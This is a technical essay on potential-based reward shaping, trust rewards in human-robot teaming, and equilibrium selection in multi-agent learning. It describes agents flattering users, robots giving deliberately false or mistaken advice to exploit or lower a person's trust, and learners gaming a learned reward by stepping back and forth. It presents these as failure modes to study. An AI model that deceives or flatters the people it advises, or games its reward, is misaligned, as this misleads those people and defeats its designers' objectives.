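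That guarantee covers only the policy the agent reaches if learning succeeds. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes basing the shaping on a language model's feedback, points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. A training run with a fixed budget may end long before the agent has had enough experience to overcome the misleading shaping.

### Protection and steering

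Choosing a much larger potential would not make the adviser in version B keep its client's trust. With Φ(high) = 300, always agreeing has a return of −290 and candour has a return of −278.95, so candour is still ahead by 11.05. The earlier bonuses changed behaviour once their weight passed a threshold, but no weight on the potential is large enough to do so.

Jenner and colleagues prove that if a shaping term preserves the optimal policies for every possible task reward, the term by itself gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. One possible task reward is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. They must remain equally good when the designer adds the shaping term, which is then the only reward, so a trust term of this kind can't contain a preference for trust.

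Because every policy gets the same total from shaping, the lapsing adviser gains nothing from damaging trust and repairing it, and the candid adviser gains nothing from switching to flattery. This also limits what shaping can do, since a fully trained single agent will value trust exactly as much as the task reward already makes it. The equal totals protect only against behaviour that the shaping term would have encouraged. If the task reward itself favours flattery, as user ratings can, flattery remains optimal after a potential is added.

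Shaping can still affect which policy an agent ends up with. If training stops early, the agent may still favour actions that the shaping reward encouraged. A potential can also influence which of several equally good policies an agent settles on. If candour in version B were worth 1.9 instead of 4, it would tie with agreement, and a potential that favoured high trust might lead the learner to agree without reducing its task reward. When several agents learn together, a potential can similarly influence which equilibrium they reach.

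A designer who wants more trust can respond to the limit in two ways. One is to use shaping only to guide learning, which suits version A. The designer can judge the potential function by how quickly the agent learns, and a poor estimate of trust will waste training time without changing the goal.

The other response is to give up exact invariance, which also removes the protection against gaming. A designer who thinks the client's trust is worth a permanent loss of task reward has only this option in version B.

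A designer can also first add the value of trust in itself to the task reward, then use a potential to help the agent learn the new objective. The potential leaves the best policy under that new reward unchanged, even if the reward is badly chosen. For example, if the designer adds a level bonus of 3 in version B and then a potential with Φ(high) = 3, the return from always agreeing falls from 40 to 37 and the return from candour falls from 35.3 to 32.3, so always agreeing still has the higher return.

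## How shaping selects among equilibria when several agents learn

An agent that learns alone for long enough ends up with a best policy for the task, whatever potential the designer chose. When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy. In the stag hunt, each hunter's best choice depends on what the other hunts, and the game has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. A potential leaves both equilibria in place but can influence which one the hunters reach.

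### Why the equilibria stay the same

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem in which the others are part of its environment. Shaping with a potential lowers the return of all the agent's policies by the same amount, the potential of the starting state, so its best responses stay the same. This holds for every agent, even if each has a different potential or only some have one, so the equilibria stay the same too.

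Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Lu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping term without the potential-based form may change the equilibria of some game. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee also covers potentials that change during training.

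The proof compares finished policies and doesn't cover how agents learn them. A single Q-learner that keeps exploring eventually corrects a bad initial guess. When several agents learn together, they can act on a bad guess in ways that make it correct. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters who both start by hunting hares can settle on hares because neither can catch a stag alone.

A potential can influence those early choices. Suppose the hunters play many rounds, and the state records what each hunted in the previous round. The designer assigns a potential of 5 to the state after a joint stag hunt and 0 to every other state, with γ = 0.9. The first joint stag hunt then earns each hunter 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 instead of 4. A hunter that has not yet learned anything about later rounds prefers stag when 8.5p > 3, where p is the chance that its partner hunts stag. Shaping therefore lowers the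 threshold for p from 0.75 to about 0.35.

The shaping bonus favors stag only temporarily, because shaping also lowers every return from the new state by 5. Once the hunter has learned this, the discounted loss of 4.5 cancels the bonus. Against a partner that ignores the previous round, the threshold then returns to 0.75. By that time the two may be hunting stag together almost every time, which would put p well above the threshold. A prosocial reward, by contrast, lowers the threshold permanently.

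### Matching, mismatching and playing safe

Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect in a small coordination game. One agent's first move takes both agents to either a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, or a risky state. In the risky state, each agent picks *a* or *b*, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: playing safe, matching on *a* and matching on *b*.

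The risky state is worth entering only if 10p − 10(1 − p) > 9, where p is now the chance of a match, so p has to be above 0.95. Two agents that have not settled on a letter match about half the time, which makes the risky state worth about 0 to them, so they could give up on it too soon.

The researchers compared agents without shaping to agents with a good potential and agents with a bad one. Both potentials gave 5 to the starting state and 10 to the risky state. The good one also gave 15 to the state after a match, while the bad one gave 15 to the state after a mismatch. All other states had 0. Another group of agents received a bonus that was not potential-based, with 5 for entering the starting state, 10 for the risky state and 30 for the mismatch state.

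The game has no discounting, so the totals are easy to add up. The table leaves out the bonus of 5 for the starting state, which is the same for every outcome, and sets the potential to 0 once the game is over:

| Outcome | Task reward | Total with good potential | Total with bad potential | Total with other bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mismatch | −10 | −15 | −15 | 30 |
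| Play safe | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

One hundred sets of agents each trained for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents reached the best behaviour, matching, 72% of the time. With the good potential they reached it 100% of the time, and with the bad potential 0%.

The bad potential encouraged agents to mismatch, but they learned to play safe, which is an equilibrium, and settled on it after about 10,000 episodes. Agents without shaping took about 29,000 episodes to settle. The agents with the other bonus learned to mismatch because it was worth 30 under their reward. Mismatching is not an equilibrium of the original game, since the first agent could get 9 instead of −10 by playing safe.

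The game is tiny, and the researchers already knew the better outcome when they wrote both potentials, but it shows how much the choice of potential can matter. A bad potential left these agents permanently with the worse outcome, whereas in single-agent learning it would only slow learning.

### Leading and following in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Three years earlier, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a potential to make an agent better at getting its partner to cooperate. In their repeated game, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player remembers only the previous round, which has four possible outcomes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 fixed rules for choosing between the two actions.

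The researchers paired each rule with a copy of itself and checked whether the pair was in equilibrium from every state. Three rules passed:

- *Always defect.*
- *Grim trigger*, which cooperates until someone defects.
- *Pavlov*, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise.

Pavlov earned by far the most on average. The learners in this study occasionally chose at random, and after an accidental defection, a Pavlov pair defects together for just one round before both cooperate again, while a grim trigger pair is very slow to recover.

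The potential of each state was the expected return of a Pavlov pair starting there. With γ = 0.9 and no random choices, that is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 if the players made the same choice last time. If they didn't, both defect once and then cooperate, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Babes and colleagues used these potentials as a Q-learner's starting values, which has the same effect as adding the shaping rewards.

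They then tested whether this agent could both lead and follow. Leading means getting a partner that learns to cooperate, for an average reward near 3. Following means finding the best response to a partner whose behaviour is fixed. The learning partner was an ordinary Q-learner, and the fixed partner always cooperated, so the best response to it was always to defect, for a reward near 4. Each pair played 40,000 rounds in each of 1,000 runs. The figures are average rewards over the last 5,000 rounds, given as lower quartile, median and upper quartile for the learning partner:

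| Agent | With a learning partner | With a partner that always cooperates (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learner with shaping | 2.25, 2.79, 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Q-learner without shaping | 1.51, 2.78, 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the partner's last move) | 2.93, 2.93, 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 | 3.00 |

Only the shaped learner did reasonably well in both columns by the researchers' standard, which required good results in at least 75% of runs. The potential helped mainly by preventing many runs from ending in mostly defection, as they would have with two ordinary learners. It made almost no difference in the median run, and the best runs were slightly worse with it.

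The effect also depended on how fast each agent learned. If the partner learned too slowly, the shaped agent adapted to the partner before the partner had adapted to it, and the advantage disappeared.

The right-hand column matters most for trust, because there the partner always cooperates and so trusts unconditionally. The shaped agent learned to exploit this partner as thoroughly as the unshaped one did. This follows from the single-agent theorem, because defecting is optimal against a partner that never stops cooperating. The potential helped the agent build cooperation with a partner that would stop cooperating if exploited, but gave it no incentive to treat a more trusting partner well.

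### Mutual trust has to be an equilibrium already

If the game is played only once, a potential can't produce cooperation. Play goes straight from the starting state to an end state, whose potential must be 0, so the shaping reward is the same for all four outcomes. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, contrasts this with rewarding each player for the sum of both payoffs, which changes the game itself and makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but argues that a designer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it.

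In the repeated game, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about later rounds. The table compares steady cooperation with defecting, using the payoffs from Babes and colleagues' game. Against Pavlov, the defecting player defects once, defects again while Pavlov punishes it, and then returns to cooperating. Against grim trigger, it defects forever.

| γ | Keep cooperating | Defect once against Pavlov | Defect for ever against grim trigger |
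| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 30 | 29.2 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.2 | 4.67 |
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 4.69 | 4.43 |

At γ = 0.9, a player gains nothing by defecting against either Pavlov or grim trigger, so a potential can help the players reach cooperation through either rule. At 0.4, Pavlov's brief punishment is too mild, and only grim trigger still deters defection. At 0.3, even permanent punishment is not enough, so steady cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. A potential lowers every entry in a row by the same amount, so it can't change which entry is highest.

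Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the general condition for Pavlov. The discount factor must exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs here, that threshold is (4 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 5, the threshold becomes 1, so no discount factor below 1 meets the condition. Babes and colleagues had noted that, with this higher payoff, players need to remember two rounds to sustain a mutually beneficial equilibrium.

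The same test applies to trust between people and AI systems. In Bashir and colleagues' model, unsafe systems become profitable once users stop checking, so safe systems with users who never check are not an equilibrium. No potential could make learners stay there, but one might help them reach the outcome that can last, where systems are safe and users check occasionally.

### From defection to cooperation, step by step

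Bertrand and colleagues also proved that starting values can determine which equilibrium learners reach. They studied self-play, in which both players use the same table of estimates to choose their actions. The players begin by always defecting and, in the simplest case, never explore.

With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, the agents reach Pavlov when the initial value of cooperating is between 10 and about 19.5 in the state after mutual defection, and between about 19.5 and 30 in the state after mutual cooperation. Potentials of 15 and 25 for these two states would work, as long as defection starts with a slightly higher value than cooperation.

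The players defect at first, and their estimate for defecting falls from about 15 towards 10, the value of endless mutual defection. As soon as it drops below their estimate of 15 for cooperating, they cooperate. In the next round they defect again, because defecting after mutual cooperation still looks slightly better. They alternate until their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, which is falling towards 19.5, drops below 25. After that, they keep cooperating.

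With a potential of 5 after mutual defection, the players would never have left the starting point, because their estimate for defecting would have risen towards 10 while their estimate for cooperating stayed at 5. The two potentials preserve the same equilibria but lead to opposite outcomes.

The result also holds with high probability for learners that explore a little, but the proof relies on self-play. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which independent learners switched between strategies but still cooperated most of the time.

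Pricing software motivated this work. If competing shops' algorithms learn to cooperate, customers pay more. The equilibrium that is best for the learners can be bad for everyone else, and a designer who uses a potential to reach it is responsible for that choice too.

### Evidence from neural networks

Learners often miss the better equilibrium without help. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with some randomness in their choices tend towards the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a two-player game with two matching equilibria, this is the one each player would choose if its partner were equally likely to take either action. In the stag hunt, it is usually the one where both hunt hare. When Garcia Segura and colleagues had small language models learn a repeated stag hunt, 90% of the ordinary runs ended with both hunting hare. A partner trained by opponent shaping consistently led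 the models to hunt stag, but that method doesn't use a potential.

It is less certain whether potentials have a similar effect on deep learners, which store their estimates in neural networks. A designer can't simply set a network's starting estimates. Bertrand and colleagues instead first trained a network against an opponent that played at random, which taught it to defect. The network then played against itself, exploring less over time, and learned Pavlov, as the table-based learners had.

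In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of eleven players in simulated football against scripted opponents, with a task reward only for goals. For the potential function, a model trained on images and captions scored how well an image of the pitch matched a written description of good play. A second model used replays to choose a new description every 50 rounds of training.

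Against hard opponents, the unshaped teams stopped improving after about 15 million steps. One player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the sidelines or gathered in a corner. The teams with the image-based potential avoided this and won more often. But a team with a simpler potential, based on how dangerous each ball position had been at the 2018 World Cup, got stuck at about the same point as the unshaped teams. When Ma and colleagues kept a single description throughout, the team's style followed it. A description of attacking play led to more shots, and one of dribbling led to more completed passes.

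All these potentials preserve the same equilibria, so the different styles fit the idea that shaping selects among them. They don't prove it, because Ma and colleagues did not check whether any of the styles was an equilibrium. Training lasted about 28 million steps, and some of the differences might have faded with more time.

Results were much weaker in a path-finding task (Abboud and Gal, 2026, *ARMS*). Agents on a grid had to reach a series of goals without blocking each other, and received their rewards in a lump every 20 steps. With one standard algorithm, a potential based on distance to the goal raised the total reward by 27% for 8 agents, 8% for 16 and 5% for 32. The distance doesn't account for obstacles or other agents, so it does little to help agents coordinate, which becomes harder as the grid fills up.

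Abboud and Gal's own method replaces the reward with a learned one, trained to rank the agents' paths in the same order as the original reward does. They prove that the equilibria would stay the same if the two rankings matched exactly. The method roughly doubled the total reward for 32 agents, but with little exploration the agents hardly ever reached a goal. Instead, they had learned to step back and forth to collect small rewards for progress. More exploration reduced this problem.

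The potential is only one of several things that determine which equilibrium learners reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studied learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that move only part of the way towards their newest estimates after each batch of play. Changing the size of that step left the equilibria the same but changed how often the learners reached each one. Smaller steps favoured cooperation in some versions of the game and defection in others. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can also improve their chances of reaching a chosen equilibrium by accounting for how their behaviour affects what the others learn. To measure a potential's effect, a designer therefore has to keep the rest of the learning algorithm fixed.

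### Does the designer need to know the answer?

One objection is that a designer who can write a good potential must already know which equilibrium the agents should reach. Babes and colleagues found their equilibrium by checking all 16 rules. With two rounds of memory there would be 16 states and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and in most realistic games there would be too many to list. Lu and colleagues point out that the ideal potential is each state's value under the equilibrium, which a designer can't calculate without a model of the game. A wrong guess can do harm, as in the coordination game.

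But a potential doesn't have to be ideal. Devlin and Kudenko's good potential ranked the states correctly without giving their true values, and the football descriptions were just short phrases about teamwork. Devlin and Kudenko add that other ways of steering learners towards the best equilibrium require knowledge of the reward function or of every agent's actions, while a potential requires neither. A designer who wants mutual trust can often say which states show it, even without knowing the policies that lead to them.

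*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) proposes using an optimiser to search for the shaping function that leads the agents to the equilibrium with the highest welfare, instead of fixing a potential in advance. The designer doesn't need to know the right equilibrium, but does need a measure of welfare and some way of finding out how the agents respond. This would be practical for software agents that a designer can train many times, but much less so for a robot and a person, who can't restart their relationship after a bad potential has led them to distrust each other.

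A designer who knows which states are good must also decide who should benefit. In the energy market, two households that want the same time slot could take turns, or one could always give way. Babes and colleagues suggest that shaping could guide players to a particular equilibrium in games like this, where each player prefers a different one. If each household's supplier designed its own potential, each would have a reason to favour the equilibrium in which the other household waits.

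## A trust reward with a bounded cost to the task

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero when the interaction ends. In a mission of fixed length, the final potential is usually not zero, and the agent can influence it. In 2023, Guo and colleagues used this fact to build a trust reward that changes the robot's best policy but reduces task performance by no more than an amount the designer sets in advance.

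### What remains when a mission ends

When the shaping rewards telescope over N steps, two terms survive:

shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The last term is the same for every policy. The middle term vanishes in an endless interaction, but if the interaction stops after N steps, the term remains and its size depends on the agent's final state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The left exit has a reward of 0 and the right exit 100, so the agent should go right. Suppose the designer carelessly assigns a potential of 1,000 to the left exit, 10 to the right exit and 0 to the state before them. Going left then earns 1,000γ, and going right earns 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent goes left.

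The adviser in version B has the same problem on its last step. Suppose trust is high, with Φ(high) = 5 and Φ(low) = 0. Agreeing earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 and candour earns 4 − 5 = −1. The adviser agrees, although candour earns four times the task reward.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends, while the same state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. With this change, agreeing earns 1 − 5 = −4 and candour still earns −1, so the adviser is candid. Cancelling the shaping reward for the last move, which Grześ had proposed earlier, doesn't work because the states just before the exits can have equally misleading potentials.

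The remedy is also needed in games. In Boutilier's coordination game, which Devlin and Kudenko used to test shaping, players earn 20 more for matching than for mismatching. A potential above 20 on the mismatch state and zero elsewhere makes mismatching a new equilibrium if the potential is still in place when the game ends.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, keep the final potential on purpose. They consider tasks whose only reward is for reaching a goal. In these tasks, Grześ's remedy gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. They train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaping rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the task reward and supplies the final policy. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency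 of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that in such tasks the final potential doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach the goal in time, which often makes the second learner unnecessary.

Both groups wanted faster learning. Guo and colleagues wanted the final potential to change what the robot does once it has finished learning.

### Capping the loss

Let ε be the largest loss of task return the designer will accept. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy for the shaped reward. Since π′ is best for the shaped reward, its shaped return is at least as high as that of π*. Both policies start in the same state, so Φ(starting state) cancels from the comparison:

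task return of π′ + γᴺ × (expected final potential under π′) ≥ task return of π* + γᴺ × (expected final potential under π*)

Rearranging gives

task loss ≤ γᴺ × (expected final potential under π′ − expected final potential under π*)

If moving from π* to π′ raises the expected final potential by at most γ⁻ᴺε, the robot loses at most ε on the task.

This argument depends very little on the potential. By the same reasoning, any bonus whose expected total differs by at most ε between policies reduces task return by at most ε. Even the fading bonus in Guo and colleagues' 2021 study had an implicit cap of about 77 in discounted reward, given its 15 sites and γ = 0.9. The 2023 method lets the designer choose an acceptable loss first and calculate the reward from it.

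The designer can't know π′ before choosing the potential, so Guo and colleagues use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The potential may vary by at most γ⁻ᴺε across all the trust states in which the mission could end. In the Beta model, where α and β record good and bad experience, those states are easy to list. A robot that makes K correct recommendations at N sites ends with

α = α₁ + w_s·K and β = β₁ + w_f·(N − K)

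Guo and colleagues consider only linear potentials, aα + bβ. Each additional correct recommendation then raises the final potential by a·w_s − b·w_f. The strongest incentive within the cap makes N times this amount equal to γ⁻ᴺε. Many pairs of a and b satisfy that equation, and they choose the one with b = 0:

Φ = γ⁻ᴺεα / (N·w_s)

### A bonus for each correct recommendation

Substituting the final value of α shows what this potential amounts to:

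γᴺΦ(final state) = εα₁ / (N·w_s) + (ε/N) × K

The robot can't affect the first term. Up to a constant, it therefore maximises

task return + (ε/N) × number of correct recommendations

The incentive is worth at most ε, because a robot collects nothing if it is never correct and ε if it is always correct. Guo and colleagues do not state the result in this form, but it follows directly from their equations.

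The incentive no longer depends on either trust weight, w_s or w_f. Like the 2021 bonus, this trust reward is in effect a bonus for correct advice. The robot still needs the trust model to predict how the person will respond to its advice.

The simpler form also gives a tighter limit on the loss. With 15 sites, as in the 2021 study, and ε = 30, each correct recommendation earns a shaping reward of 2. If this reward raises the expected number of correct recommendations from 5 to 12, the task loss is at most 7 × 2 = 14.

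The bonus for a correct recommendation is ε/N at every site when valued at the start of the mission, but task rewards are discounted more at later sites. At site 15, the bonus is therefore worth 2 / 0.9¹⁴ = 8.7 relative to the task reward there. In the 2021 study, by contrast, the weight fell almost to zero by the last site.

Discounting also weakens the guarantee. The cap applies to the discounted return, in which a point lost at site 15 counts as only 0.23 of a point. A team that cares equally about injuries at every site could lose more than ε in undiscounted points.

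The problem grows with longer missions. With 100 sites and ε = 30, a correct recommendation at the last site is worth about 10,000 in that site's terms, while the largest task penalty is 110. The robot would ignore the task there, and the loss would barely reduce the discounted return. A designer who wants to protect the task at the last site as much as at the first should use a discount factor of 1, which is possible because the mission is finite.

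Grześ restores policy invariance by setting the final potential to zero. Here that would remove all of the steering, which comes entirely from the final potential. Shaping would change every policy's return by −Φ(starting state), and the robot would go back to its original best policy, including any false advice.

### The simulated rescue mission

Guo and colleagues tested the reward on the 2021 mission, with its advice about protective gear and the same penalties. Each penalty is the health loss plus 0.2 times the time cost:

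| Threat | Gear | Health loss | Time cost | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | worn | 1 | 300 | 61 |
| yes | not worn | 100 | 50 | 110 |
| no | worn | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| no | not worn | 0 | 30 | 6 |

The discount factor is 0.9. The simulated person obeys the reverse psychology model, and the robot knows this rule and the person's trust weights.

Guo and colleagues calculated the best policy and its advice at the first site for many combinations of α₁ and β₁. The robot estimated the danger there at 6%, so the honest advice was to leave the gear off. Without shaping (ε = 0), the robot switched to false advice when trust fell below about one half. It gave honest advice for more combinations with ε = 30, and for most of them with ε = 300. The task loss stayed within ε.

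The last site is simple enough to check by hand because there are no later sites to consider. If its estimated danger is also 6%, the expected penalty is 12.2 when the person leaves the gear off and 50.7 when they wear it. At a trust level of t, the team's expected penalty is therefore 38.4 × (1 − 2t) higher with honest advice than with false advice. Honest advice is also 88 percentage points more likely to be correct. In a mission of 15 sites with ε = 30, this raises the expected trust reward by 0.88 × 8.7 = 7.7, so the robot is honest whenever trust is above 0.40. With ε = 300, the increase is 77, and the robot is honest at any level of trust.

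But a cap of 300 is very loose. In the 2021 simulations, a mission that started with low trust lost about 770 points, or roughly 400 after discounting if the losses are spread evenly over the sites. A designer who sets ε = 300 therefore accepts a possible loss equal to three quarters of the discounted total. The actual loss may have been far smaller, but Guo and colleagues report only that it stayed within the cap. They show how the robot's advice changed but give no figures for trust at the end of the mission, so we can't tell how much trust the robot gained.

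### Why distrustful people seem more valuable

Guo and colleagues noticed that, as ε increased, the shaped return became higher when the robot started with a distrustful person than with a trusting one. They suggest this happened because the shaping reward had come to dominate the total and low-trust states might offer more potential for earning it.

The first reason is right, but the −Φ(starting state) term gives a simpler explanation for the pattern. The starting potential is proportional to α₁, the person's good experience so far, and the robot's return falls by that amount. After adding the constant part of the final potential, the shaped return contains

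−(γ⁻ᴺ − 1)εα₁ / (N·w_s)

With ε = 300 and the settings from 2021 (N = 15 and w_s = 10), this is −386 for a person with α₁ = 50 and −771 for one with α₁ = 100. The difference of 386 is larger than 300, the most that correct advice can add.

Good advice to a distrustful person doesn't earn a larger total bonus either, since each correct recommendation adds ε/N at every level of trust. The sum of the shaping rewards is higher only because the starting potential is lower. If this explanation is correct, the shaped return should also be high for someone with little experience of either kind, whose trust is neutral. Calculating the task return and the shaping total separately for each starting state would be an easy way to check this.

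The pattern doesn't affect the advice, because the robot can't choose its starting state. It could still mislead a designer who uses the shaped return to predict which teams will do well. The task return is the right measure for that prediction, and with larger values of ε it was higher for people who started with more trust.

### Steering trust towards a target

Guo and colleagues also propose a version for calibrated trust. The designer chooses a target trust level t* and looks for a potential that gives the robot a positive shaping reward when trust moves towards t* and a negative one when it moves away. Guo and colleagues state this condition but do not give a particular potential or simulate the result.

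One candidate is

Φ = −γ⁻ᴺε × |trust − t*|

Trust lies between 0 and 1, so this potential varies by at most γ⁻ᴺε and the cap still holds. The potential doesn't meet the condition at every step, because discounting can leave the robot with a small positive reward even when trust moves slightly away from the target. Over the whole mission, though, the shaping reward adds up to a constant minus ε times the final distance from the target. With ε = 30 and a target of 0.8, finishing at 0.5 instead of on target lowers that total by 9.

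Only trust at the end of the mission counts. The robot gets the same total whether trust was near 0.8 throughout or reached that level only at the last site. In the Beta model, late corrections are difficult because later outcomes change trust less, so the robot would have some reason to start early.

Choosing the target is harder than writing the potential. If a person counts failures twice as much as successes and the robot is correct 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.82. If the designer sets t* = 0.9 to match the robot's reliability, trust will stay below the target in the long run. If the designer sets t* = 0.6, the robot has to lower trust, which in this model it can do only by giving wrong advice. It would have to be correct just 75% of the time, giving wrong advice in one in six of the cases where it would have been right.

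A real robot could lower excessive trust by explaining what it is bad at, but explanations don't change a trust score that counts only successes and failures. A reward for calibrated trust therefore needs a trust model that responds to honest communication. Otherwise the reward encourages the robot to lower excessive trust by making deliberate mistakes, up to the cap on task loss.

### How far the guarantee reaches

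The theorem compares policies under an accurate model of the person. If the model is wrong, the robot can lose more than ε through bad predictions alone. In the 2021 simulations with low initial trust and no trust bonus, a robot that wrongly assumed disuse scored 110 points less than one that correctly assumed reverse psychology. The 2023 simulation avoids this problem by assuming the robot has already learned the person's trust weights and that the person follows one fixed rule throughout.

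Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a potential can violate it without lowering the task return. For example, if honest advice already gives the best task return at every site, a bonus for correct advice, however large, leaves the policy unchanged.

They also leave other forms of potential for future research. A linear potential in α and β always gives every correct recommendation the same bonus, so it can't prioritize repairing very low trust. A curved potential could, because it could make an additional success worth more when there have been few. The cap would still hold if the potential's total variation stayed within γ⁻ᴺε.

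### Evidence from people

No published experiment appears to have tested the 2023 reward with people. *ToP-ToM* (2023) also addresses robots that exploit reverse psychology. Its robot estimates the other party's trust and adjusts its reward accordingly, but this work was also done in simulation.

The 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues is the closest human study of the earlier bonus, but it had no comparison group without the bonus. The same researchers then dropped the bonus, arguing in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that a robot doesn't need one if it shares the person's priorities and assumes that a distrustful person will use their own judgement instead of doing the opposite of what the robot recommends.

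Data from *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) allow a rough test of that assumption. In the study, 24 students each completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different robot each time. One robot assumed that the student shared its priorities between health and time. Another learned the student's priorities but used them only to predict trust and behaviour. The third adopted the student's priorities as its own.

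If trust ratings can stand in for probabilities, as both models assume, each model predicts how often the students should have followed the advice. The disuse predictions below also assume that the students' own judgement matched the advice half the time:

| Robot | Average trust | Agreements out of 40 | Reverse psychology predicts | Disuse predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| assumed shared priorities | 0.42 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
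| learned priorities for prediction only | 0.45 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 29.0 |
| adopted the student's priorities | 0.65 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 33.0 |

The disuse model fits much better. Its prediction is too low for the third robot, probably because that robot's advice matched the students' own choices more than half the time. A trust rating isn't really a probability, and the averages could hide a few students who did the opposite of what the robot advised. Still, most of these students don't seem to have behaved like the person in the 2023 simulation. If other people are like these students, a robot would have much less to gain from false advice, and the trust reward would have less to correct.

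Trust in the third robot was about 20 points higher than in the others, although it received no reward for trust. The second robot had almost as much information about the student but kept its own objectives, and trust in it was hardly higher than in the first. Team performance did not differ significantly among the three. But Bhat and colleagues scored performance by each student's stated priorities, so the result doesn't show how much performance the third robot gave up when measured by the designer's priorities, which is the loss ε is meant to limit.

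A robot doesn't always benefit from adopting the person's priorities. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, report two experiments with 54 people in total. When the robot began with a good estimate of what people typically want, adapting further brought no clear gain in trust or performance. When it began without that estimate, adapting raised trust but left performance unchanged. This work extends the study of 24 students, so its results are not independent of that study's.

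Planning with trust in mind can also improve performance. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), 20 people supervised a robot that collected objects and could ask for assistance. The median score was 84 when the robot's policy took trust into account and 69 when it did not. The study tested the effect of considering trust at all, so it doesn't show what adding a reward for trust would achieve.

The merging experiment by Mun and colleagues comes closest to testing an explicit trust term with a limit on what it may cost. Their planner minimises

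β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

where β, unrelated to the β of the Beta model, sets the balance between the two. The planner also treats success at the immediate task as a strict constraint, so trust can't be traded for a failed merge. The trust cost measures how unpredictable the car's behaviour is, without any estimate of the driver's trust. The drivers' higher trust in the controller that balanced the two costs is nevertheless encouraging evidence for limiting what a trust term may cost, but the limit in this experiment came from a constraint on the task, not from a potential.

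## What the potential-based form does not protect against

Potential-based shaping gives an agent no extra reward for gaming trust. It does not change rewards from other sources, and its guarantee holds only if the designer follows the formula exactly and the agent learns well enough to find the best policy.

### Faults in the task reward

Suppose candour in version B is worth 4, but the designer credits it with only 1.5 because most of the benefit arrives after the last measurement. Under the recorded reward, always agreeing returns 10 and candour returns 1.5 / 0.19 = 7.9. A potential with Φ(high) = 3 lowers both returns by 3, to 7 and 4.9. The adviser still does best by always agreeing with the client, and no other potential would change that.

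A good potential can even make the adviser learn to flatter sooner. The ideal potential for this faulty reward is its own optimal value function, which is 10 at high trust and 9 at low trust. At high trust, agreeing then gives a shaped reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, while candour gives 1.5 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.4. The adviser can learn that flattery brings more reward after trying each action once.

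A potential can't fill gaps in the task reward either. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the incentive to end an episode at the goal rather than elsewhere has to come from the task reward. If a mission's reward is the same whether or not the person leaves distrustful, adding an exact potential won't give the robot a reason to prefer either outcome.

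Bahrpeyma points out that potential-based shaping assumes the task reward is known and correct. On that view, shaping works as intended when it preserves a fault in the task reward, and the designer should fix that reward. This seems right when the designer can inspect the reward, but the advice helps less when a model has learned the reward from people's ratings, because nobody can directly compare that reward with the real objective.

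### Training that stops short of the best policy

Even the ideal potential can fail to help within a fixed training budget, as Müller and Kudenko showed on a 25-by-25 grid. Every correct move earned a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every wrong move earned less. Q-learners whose estimates all started at 0.01 learned the route quickly, but those whose estimates started at all 1 or all −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps.

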